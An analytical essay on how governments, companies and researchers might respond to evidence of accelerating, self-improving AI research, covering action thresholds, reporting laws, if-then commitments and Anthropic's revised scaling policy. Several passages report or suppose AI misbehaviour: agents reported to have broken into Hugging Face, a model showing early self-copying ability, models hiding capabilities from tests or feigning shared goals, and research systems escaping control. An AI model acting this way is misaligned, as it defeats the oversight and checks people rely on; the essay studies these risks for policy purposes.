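The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should prefer measures that help whether or not a takeoff comes. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can't guide policy, because forecasters have no similar past events to base them on, as they do for car accidents, and no exact model, as they do for poker. The effects of a restriction are also uncertain. Limiting who can build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence,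 but it would also concentrate power and leave many services dependent on the same few models.

Doing nothing for this reason would repeat the safe uncertainty fallacy, since it treats p as small. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal democracy to limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Both people in the earlier coding example would support a reporting rule, but only one would support a restriction with a threshold of 25%. A government that has to justify itself to both could therefore adopt only the reporting rule. If applied strictly, though, this standard gives the most sceptical reasonable person a veto. Governments often restrict people despite such disagreement, for example to control an epidemic or prevent a bank from failing.

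Their alternative is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They would fund research on AI risks, hire more technical experts into government, build early-warning systems and protect whistleblowers. They also cautiously favour open models and more competition, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore want governments to be ready to change course, which would require a way to detect changes in AI's trajectory.

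*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes when stronger measures need more justification. In its account, an intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The paper cites American controls on encryption software, which the government defended as a way to stop criminals from hiding their messages. Courts and later administrations rolled the controls back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

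By this test, a limit on automated research inside a company is less extraordinary than a ban on releasing a model. A ban on release burdens the developer because somebody else might misuse its product, whereas a company is directly responsible for the danger that its own research system might escape its control. The limit would still be precautionary, and a president who imposed it by emergency order would still bypass normal lawmaking.

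Resilience works best when defenders have time. IFP estimates that Chinese models and open-weight models (which anyone can download) trail the leading American ones by about eight months, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare for a new capability before it spreads widely. If progress became twice as fast everywhere, they would have about four months, too little time to replace a hospital's old software or build a vaccine factory. Better defences in society also would not restore a company's control over its own research systems.

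Resilience can still reduce the need for restrictions. If better defences had already cut the possible harm in the running example from 100 to 40, the action threshold would rise from 10% to 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that governments neglect such defences because they require many agencies to cooperate and legislators to provide money, whereas a president acting alone can order a restriction.

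### Matching proposals to the evidence

Neither Chan and colleagues nor IFP attach a probability to each of their proposals, but the costs and side effects suggest an order.

| Evidence needed | Proposed measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No more than exists already | Reporting on automated research, whistleblower protection, research on verification, emergency plans, war games, defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses | They cost little or are useful anyway |
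| Signs that AI is speeding up research at leading companies | Auditors inside companies, independent tests before internal use, isolated networks for the riskiest systems | They burden few companies, but give outsiders access to sensitive work |
| Strong signs that the acceleration will continue and is dangerous | Limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, safety conditions for further development, pauses of particular workloads in data centres | They delay benefits, and governments could abuse them |

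METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before already provides the evidence in the second row for that company. But a rule that applied only to companies with findings like this would punish Anthropic for letting METR measure its progress. Chan and colleagues suggest stricter reporting and auditing for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold. This would be fairer because a company couldn't avoid the rule by refusing to be measured.

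The two sets of proposals differ on whether reporting should be compulsory. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies give officials and outside auditors standard figures, such as how much of the research AI does and how quickly algorithms improve. IFP wants companies to publish most of this information voluntarily. It would use legal mandates only for how companies manage risks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and specify how their models should behave.

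Voluntary publication avoids writing the wrong indicators into law, but a company has little reason to publish figures that would justify restricting it. Confidential reports to a government would better address Anthropic's worry about helping rivals, as long as the government could keep them secret.

Some preparations also make later restrictions less burdensome. IFP wants the US government to work with industry on technology that could verify limits on AI research. For example, power meters in a data centre could indicate what kind of work its chips are doing, or a computer could repeat a small sample of a company's calculations to check that it had reported them honestly. Even by optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on this, and a good cluster of chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars.

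Without such tools, a government might have to shut down whole data centres to stop one kind of research. In the earlier figures, a joint halt cost 15 units and prevented 75 units of harm, so the threshold was 20%. If verification let a government stop only the dangerous work, and this cut the cost to 8 units while preventing the same harm, the threshold would fall to about 11%.

IFP also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines for handling a rapid rise in capabilities, including thresholds for unacceptable risk. It doesn't claim that current automation already justifies carrying them out, or ask governments or companies to commit to a particular set. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid overregulating for now while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. But if acceleration becomes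 clear only when little time is left, a government with excellent staff and no legal authority to act would still have to wait for its legislature.

### Would acceleration trigger a legal duty?

By December 2026, governments had adopted several rules, and the US Congress was considering others. The table shows what each would require if a company's AI progress began to speed up.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements | Does acceleration trigger a duty? |
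|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Not by itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | No fixed trigger, but the European Commission can demand information or changes |
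| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No, and it is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use | Only if the company's assessment treats it as such a risk |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in Congress in June 2026 | Incident reports that also cover models used only internally | Yes, in some cases |

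The state laws cover models that companies use only internally. But IFP points out that neither law requires disclosure specific to automated research, and that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, so a threshold for acceleration in the framework could have some legal force, although the company writes the framework and can change it.

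The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Officials can therefore respond to acceleration, although they aren't required to act at any set threshold. It is less clear how far these powers extend to a model that a company never releases. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules, including the EU's code of practice for such developers, either don't cover internal research adequately or don't specify which indicators to report.

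The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to making acceleration itself a reason to report. It would cover an internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, this excludes the most common case, in which a person instructs the model to do the research, as happens when Claude leads a piece of research at Anthropic. A company could therefore automate almost all of its research without triggering the duty to report, as long as people kept assigning the work.

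The White House accord has a different weakness: nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could still be useful if the companies agreed to let it measure the pace of research and report the result to the government.

Anthropic told investors when it met its own acceleration threshold in November 2026. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose serious risks to its business, whether or not those risks threaten anyone else. A privately owned company has no such duty to the public and could cross a similar threshold without announcing it.

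## How much evidence should move a researcher?

If a private company crosses a threshold without announcing it, its researchers may be the only people who can warn others. University researchers see less, but they are less likely to offend an employer by speaking out. Both groups have to decide what to believe about a takeoff, what to say in public and what to work on, and these decisions need different amounts of evidence.

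Changing a belief takes the least evidence, since even a weak sign should count for a little. A researcher who puts the chance of self-accelerating progress at 10% and sees a sign with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should move to about 14%. Five independent signs of that strength would take her to about 46%, but if she dismisses each one because it proves nothing by itself, she will still be at 10%.

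### Should researchers declare that a takeoff has begun?

Researchers often accept or reject a hypothesis rather than just adjust an estimate, then speak and work as though the matter were settled. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this step always involves an ethical judgment. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

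On this view, two researchers with the same estimate can disagree about whether to announce a takeoff, because one worries more about a false alarm and the other about acting too late.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do with that probability. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. If a scientist declares the batch safe, a doctor may use it too readily, and if she declares it unsafe, a vet loses a usable vaccine. Always applying the strictest standard would be too strict for everyone whose decision requires less certainty.

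This advice suits a takeoff well because the possible responses have different thresholds. In the earlier examples, a reporting rule required a probability of 1%, a joint halt 20% and a halt by one company alone 80%. If a researcher puts the chance at 15%, stating that number is useful for all three decisions. Announcing that no takeoff is coming would give officials a reason to reject the reporting rule, and announcing that one is coming would give them a reason to order a halt.

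Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, and so still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted this objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that they might be fatal to it. He also conceded that his view doesn't look much like ordinary science, since textbooks give the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities.

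Jeffrey seems right about what to report, but Rudner's argument still applies to when and how to report it. A researcher has to decide whether to publish a rough estimate now or spend three months improving it, and those months could matter a lot in a takeoff. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form their reports have to take. An official may want to hear "low", "medium" or "high", and an adviser whose estimate is 15% can't choose a word without considering which mistake would be worse.

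### Do scientists understate danger?

A researcher who reports probabilities can still skew them. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen argued that "scientific reticence" was keeping people from hearing about a potentially large rise in sea level. He thought delay was dangerous because the climate system responds slowly, so future changes could be out of control by the time they became obvious. Speaking out can also put funding at risk. Hansen recalled that after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of the paper.

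In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) found that scientists' forecasts had underestimated at least some important features of global warming, particularly in the physical science assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it came from scientific norms such as restraint, dispassion and moderation. In Rudner's terms, a scientist who follows these norms may treat a false alarm as a worse mistake than a missed warning without deciding that it is.

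The Canadian news site Pieuvre describes two other findings. In 2008, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. found that sea level had risen faster than two of the three previous IPCC reports predicted. A 2009 review of hundreds of climate studies found that scientists had underestimated what would happen on several subjects and overestimated it on none.

But the forecasts may have been low because the models left out processes that nobody yet knew how to calculate, such as the way ice sheets break up, rather than because scientists were reticent. Hansen's own suggestion, that sea level could rise by five metres this century if ice loss accelerated, shows why scientists value caution. Glaciologists replying on the climate blog RealClimate (2008) agreed that it was reasonable to consider very high rates, but objected to presenting an untested hypothesis as a supported theory. The two sides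 might have disagreed less if Hansen had given a probability for the five-metre rise.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers lean the same way. Experts have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and some academics in the interview study feared ridicule for discussing an intelligence explosion. But AI companies, unlike climate scientists, sell a product that looks more impressive when forecasts are more alarming. According to a Reuters explainer in TimesLIVE, some critics suspect that these companies issue warnings to attract interest and to win regulations that would burden smaller rivals. The same article reports that AI-related shares fell after the executives' calls for a slowdown in September 2026, so such warnings are not obviously good for business.

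Academics therefore probably lean towards understatement, while company researchers have reasons to lean either way. Correcting everyone's estimates by the same amount would be a mistake.

Understating a risk can also do harm, even when it feels responsible. Suppose a researcher believes the chance of a takeoff is 12% but says 5% to sound moderate. A government that trusts her will reject a response with a threshold of 10%, even though her real estimate would justify it. If officials learn that researchers halve their estimates, they may start doubling them. They will then treat an honest 12% as 24%, which is enough for a joint halt.

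### Two warnings from inside Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduces his announcement on X, in which he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express fear in private.

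The former Anthropic researcher relied mainly on what he had heard from colleagues. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". He also cited the progress he had seen and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, but didn't think current models could cause extinction.

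Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He agreed that current models were not an extinction threat, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. His reason was that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. Alignment is his field, so his judgment deserves some weight, but he didn't show how he arrived at the number.

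Hubinger's statement is easier to use because it has a probability and a period, while "could" is consistent with a 1% chance or a 50% chance. The two men were also talking about different dates. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a little over 4% by the end of 2030.

Neither gave a probability of takeoff. A 10% chance of extinction could come from a 20% chance of a takeoff that is fatal half the time, or from an 80% chance of one that is fatal an eighth of the time. A government would need to know which, because many of its responses depend on the probability of the takeoff itself.

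Coxon's circumstances make it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone trying to make the company look bad would probably have left out. He worried about what the pressure to win would lead companies to do later.

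Both warnings are good evidence that some insiders are afraid, but weaker evidence that their fear is justified. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, also supported Coxon's thread, but colleagues who see the same data and hear the same arguments don't form their views independently. The employees' open letter has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because its signatories work at several companies.

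Researchers don't need to be sure before they publish an estimate with their reasons, because an estimate of 15% is not a false alarm if nothing happens. Naming a date is riskier. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. Coxon took a similar risk when he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

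A forecast spread over several periods holds up better if the first period passes without the predicted event. Ord calculates that the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, imply a 28% chance that AI powerful enough to transform society will arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If this term ends without such AI, nobody has to abandon the forecast. With no other evidence, the remaining probabilities rise to about 49%, 18% and 33%.

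### When to do which kind of work

A researcher can revise an estimate in a minute, but changing research fields can take years. In a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, Ord explained that some of this work is worth more if people do it late, because they are "nearsighted" about distant dangers. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that it was the wrong kind, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway.

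Other work is more useful if people do it early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if somebody notices soon. New skills last for the rest of a career, and recruits can bring in more recruits. Research with many successive stages also needs an early start, because extra people can't do the last stage before the first is finished. Ord was least certain about this last reason.

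Ord thought it plausible that specific research done too early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on recruiting or correcting the field's course could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. But he was relying on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an August 2026 interview, Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038, and he can't rule out that it will arrive within nine months. A shorter wait weakens the case for postponing specific research.

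Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added another reason to start early. If AI arrives soon, only today's researchers can prepare for it, whereas if it arrives late, many others will have worked on the problem too. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra hour is then worth half as much if the total is twice as large. He compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now:

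value of work for early AI / value of work for late AI = P × N × R

P is how probable early arrival is compared with late arrival. N is how much better people can tell what will be useful for early AI. R is how many times more work the late problem will receive in total. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians gave

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

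So work preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable as work preparing for late AI, although early arrival was much less likely. These medians come from five to eight people who disagreed widely. Combining all the lowest estimates gives a ratio of about 0.1, and combining all the highest gives about 150. In a second model, work done now causes more work later, and the ratio falls to 0.66, which favours preparing for late AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models.

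### Does a 10% chance justify 10% of the effort?

Suppose a field has 100 hours to divide between preparing for an early takeoff, which has a 10% chance, and preparing for a late one, which has a 90% chance. Later researchers will add another 400 hours to the late problem, but nobody can add any to the early one. If x hours go to the early problem, the late one receives 500 − x in total. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, the best split makes an extra hour equally valuable on both:

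0.1 / x = 0.9 / (500 − x)

which gives x = 50. A 10% chance therefore justifies half of the effort. The next table changes the assumptions.

| Assumption | Best share for the early takeoff |
|---|---|
| Later researchers add 400 hours | 50% |
| Later researchers add nothing | 10% |
| They add 400 hours, and each hour spent now on the late problem also leads to seven more hours later | 15% |
| They add 400 hours, but research could finish in time in only one early takeoff in ten | 5.5% |

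The third row represents work such as training students. In the last row, most early takeoffs would come too soon for any new research to help, so the 10% chance justifies only about half as much effort as its probability suggests. The formula also exaggerates the value of the first few hours, because an hour's work on a hard problem usually achieves nothing. The true share in that row may therefore be zero.

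An individual also has to consider what everyone else is working on. If 60 of the 100 hours in the first row already go to the early problem, an extra hour is worth about 23% more on the late one. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for early AI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily.

### What switching costs if no takeoff comes

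Switching to short-term work can mean giving up a doctorate, a new organisation or a line of basic research that would have produced results in ten years. Ord considers a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after they account for the chance that transformative AI arrives early.

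Short-term work can also become outdated. Ord points out that nine years earlier there were no large language models, so research tailored to today's systems may not apply to those of 2035. And if many researchers publicly change course for a takeoff that doesn't come, people may take their next warning less seriously. But Cotton-Barratt also noticed that the fear of looking foolish discourages people from preparing for an unlikely early arrival, since they will probably look foolish afterwards even if the decision was right.

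The action threshold also applies to careers. Suppose a researcher's current project is worth 10 if no takeoff comes in the next five years and nothing if one does. Short-term work would be worth 30 if a takeoff comes and 4 if it doesn't. Switching gains her 30 if a takeoff comes and loses her 6 if it doesn't, so her threshold is 6/36, or about 17%. If the probability of a takeoff is 10%, she should stay, even if the field should put half of its effort into short-term work. A colleague with more flexible skills, who would lose only 2 by switching, should switch at about 6%. If switching would also strand the first researcher's doctoral students, at a further loss of 4 if no takeoff comes, her threshold rises to 25%.

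She could also reduce her loss from a later switch, for example by keeping up with current models or finding someone who could take over her project. If that cut her loss from 6 to 3, her threshold would fall to about 9%, and a 10% chance of a takeoff would be enough for her to move.

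## Can responses be fixed before the evidence arrives?

A researcher who keeps up with current models so that she can change fields quickly is preparing for a decision she hasn't made yet. Companies and governments can go further and decide in advance, by promising to take a specific action if a specific sign appears.

One reason to fix responses in advance is that judgement shifts under pressure. Suppose a company decides in a quiet year that it will halt its largest training run if it estimates the chance of a takeoff at 30% or more. By the time its estimate reaches 30%, the run is half finished, investors are waiting and a rival is close behind. The company should raise its threshold if a halt would now do more harm to society than it had expected, but not if a halt has only become more expensive for the company. The people deciding may find it hard to tell which has happened.

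The other reason applies even to someone whose judgement never shifts. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan can stop being the best choice once other people have responded to it, a problem economists call time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. But if people build there anyway, it will want to protect their houses. People expect this, so they build.

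A threat to halt AI research can fail in the same way. Suppose safeguards would cost a company 5 units and a halt would cost it 20. If the company believes the government will halt anyone who automates research without safeguards, it adopts them and no halt is needed. But suppose that if it went ahead without them, so many businesses would come to depend on its models that a halt would cause society 15 units of harm and prevent only 10. A government that decides case by case wouldn't order the halt, and the company can predict this, so it skips the safeguards. A law that made the halt automatic would lead the company to adopt them, even though nobody would want to carry out the halt if the company didn't.

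### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of such promises in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. It has four parts:

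- The trigger is a model that would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%.
- The action is to store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it, and release it only in ways that reliably stop users from getting this advice. A developer that can't do both shouldn't even keep the model.
- The judge decides whether a model has met the trigger. At first this is the company itself, with some oversight from its board. Karnofsky hopes that outside auditors and regulators will take over.
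- The deadline is the moment the model gains the capability. Since nobody can identify that moment exactly, the developer should act when simpler tests suggest that it is near.

People can agree on a promise like this even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect the promise to lead to real protections, and those who think it will never come can expect the promise to require little more than testing. This is useful in preparing for a takeoff, because informed observers disagree widely about it.

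But the Carnegie Endowment paper also warns that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than dangers that build up through many small events. AI takes over research one task at a time, so there may be no day when a trigger has clearly been met.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out a series of AI safety levels with increasingly strict protections, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

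The company planned to test its models every three months, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as extra chips. If a model triggered a test before the next level's protections were ready, the company would stop training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, the company could design a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to dangerous, training would stay paused until the protections were in place.

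The company could loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. The board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as the company recorded the change before acting on it.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest protections are now among the recommendations, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing.

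Anthropic gives three reasons for the change:

1. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.
2. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the political climate had turned against regulation.
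3. The higher levels might require protections that no company can provide alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

The company says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the work on the new version and defends it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the more demanding thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without a pause or something equally drastic. He thinks that if Anthropic had paused alone while the evidence was unclear, most people would have thought it was crying wolf. He also says that a large voluntary pause was never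 a core goal of these policies.

Karnofsky acknowledges that many people see any loosening of such a policy as dishonourable. He says they worry that AI companies will do the wrong thing when it matters, and that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. He replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had permanently bound itself.

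That impression was reasonable. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. Karnofsky says the policy always allowed for changes if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but the emergency clause in the 2023 text was much narrower.

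### What a promise is worth when only its maker enforces it

Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned that its thresholds were hard to judge. But it could have foreseen competition from less careful rivals, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news. The demanding thresholds had also come much closer, and time inconsistency predicts that a promise will lose its appeal as the moment to keep it approaches. A promise that was a mistake from the start could lose its appeal in the same way, so this case can't fully separate the two explanations.

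The promise did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of protections, although it wasn't sure its model required them. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the policy, the company wouldn't have built such strong defences against people seeking weapons advice from its models.

A company will usually keep a promise that nobody else enforces if keeping it costs less than the embarrassment of breaking it. For example, if the embarrassment would cost 10 units, the company will install a safeguard that costs 4 but won't accept a two-year pause that costs 200. Such promises are therefore least reliable for the most drastic responses. The Carnegie Endowment paper warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments wouldn't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. An outside penalty would have to be very large to make a company accept a long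 pause.

### What counts as human approval?

Some scientists want a limit that applies to everyone. In March 2024, an international group meeting in Beijing proposed several red lines for AI, one of which Field and colleagues quote as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version, which also covers AI that improves other AI systems and requires human "assistance" as well as approval.

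A rule that requires only human approval lets a company automate all of its research as long as somebody signs it off. Requiring people to assist as well would forbid full automation, even when everyone involved approves of it.

Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what makes approval meaningful. A person could approve every change to the code, every experiment, every training run, or a plan for the whole year. If AI agents propose 1,000 changes a day, a reviewer working eight hours has about 29 seconds for each. Approving only the large training runs is much easier, but then nobody checks the work that leads up to them.

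The person approving also has to understand the proposal. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, and not let AI assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. An auditor could test the reviewers by mixing some deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many they reject.

After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer and colleagues defined two thresholds. A company reaches the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If Kwa is right that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, some companies may already have passed it. The second comes when AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with limited compute and help from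 only a handful of people.

They call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Most safety measures take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited for either threshold before starting would be too late.

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about red lines. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. Another said that any AI includes some intelligence, and so does a compiler optimisation (a routine technique for making software run faster), which makes "self-improvement" hard to define. A former employee of a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five interviewees clearly preferred reporting and other forms of transparency to fixed limits.

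### A graded plan

A government can attach a different response to each level of evidence, so it doesn't have to choose between reporting rules and a single red line. The figures in the next table are illustrative. As before, c is the net cost of a step if no takeoff follows, b is its net benefit if one does, and p* is c / (b + c). For the halt, c is higher than in the earlier examples because the halt lasts longer.

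| Step | c | b | p* | Justified at 10%? | Likelihood ratio still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | 1 | 30 | 3% | Yes | None |
| Auditors inside leading companies | 3 | 37 | 7.5% | Yes | None |
| A 30-day wait before new models do research | 8 | 42 | 16% | No | 1.7 |
| A halt to the largest training runs | 30 | 70 | 30% | No | 3.9 |

At a probability of 10%, the reporting duties gain 2.1 on average (0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 1), while the halt loses 20 (0.1 × 70 − 0.9 × 30).

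The last column helps a government choose its triggers. To justify the halt, it needs a sign that is about four times as likely if a takeoff is coming as if it isn't. A plan might therefore require every company to stop its largest runs within two weeks if an outside assessor finds that any leading company has made progress at three times its 2025 pace for three months. Deciding whether this sign meets that standard takes judgement, but people can argue about it before anyone knows which company it will affect.

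Preparing for a halt can be worthwhile long before ordering one is justified. Suppose that a year of new evidence has a 20% chance of raising the probability from 10% to 50%, and an 80% chance of lowering it to zero. At 50%, a halt gains 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 on average. If the government can order a halt in time only by preparing now, preparation is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, which justifies spending 1 on inspectors, legal powers and a rehearsal. But if the evidence could only move the probability to 5% or 15%, it would never justify the halt, and the preparation would be wasted. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend preparing policies in advance and activating them as evidence emerges.

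Earlier steps also raise the threshold for later ones, as better defences do. If auditors and waiting periods had already removed 30 of the 100 units of harm that the halt would otherwise prevent, the halt's threshold would rise from 30% to about 43%.

### How triggers fail

A trigger can go off too late. Anthropic's first policy aimed to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute between its warning tests and real danger. The company later gave an example of a normal year in which compute and algorithms together bring a 9-fold gain. At that pace, a sixfold margin would last about ten months, and at twice that pace, about five. If the protections take two years to prepare, the margin has to be 81-fold at the normal pace and more than 6,500-fold at the doubled one. Setting the margin in months, using a forecast that allows for acceleration, would be safer. In October 2024 the company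 dropped the sixfold margin because it didn't think the science of testing could support such a precise figure.

Companies can also satisfy a trigger's wording without serving its purpose. A company could keep one employee approving everything its AI proposes, or divide a large training run into several that each fall just below the limit. The AI could also interfere with the measurement. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 policy that a sufficiently advanced misaligned model might recognise some tests and hide what it can do. It would help to use several signs that are hard to manipulate at the same time, and to let the judge act on clear evasion.

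Revision is harder to prevent, because some revisions are improvements. According to its published change log, Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stricter protections in October 2024 when a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define each new level before reaching it. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its third level of security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it put that level into effect the same month. It argued that the dangers in question didn't depend much on theft by employees.

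These changes were all public, and Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of many versions. But the policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, as the Anthropic version list shows, and few outsiders will study them all. A mandatory six-month delay before changes take effect would stop a company from loosening a trigger it was about to reach. The delay would also keep a bad trigger in place for six months, so it should apply only to changes that weaken the policy.

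People may choose the wrong trigger even if nobody tampers with it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines triggers someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' goals. It argues that models have now done or nearly done everything on the list, so companies should pause. Companies may not have paused because they gradually got used to these behaviors, or because they learned that a model can behave deceptively in some situations without being very dangerous. The author also wrote the list knowing what models had done, so it is weaker evidence than a promise someone actually made in 2020.

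### When a rigid rule sounds a false alarm

A trigger that is barely strong enough to justify a halt will usually be wrong. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of cases where a takeoff is coming and 20% of cases where it isn't. If the probability of a takeoff was 10% beforehand, the sign raises it to about 31%, which is barely enough for the halt in the table. About 69% of the halts it triggers would therefore be false alarms. A government that didn't explain this beforehand could lose the public's trust after the first false alarm, even if it had followed its plan correctly.

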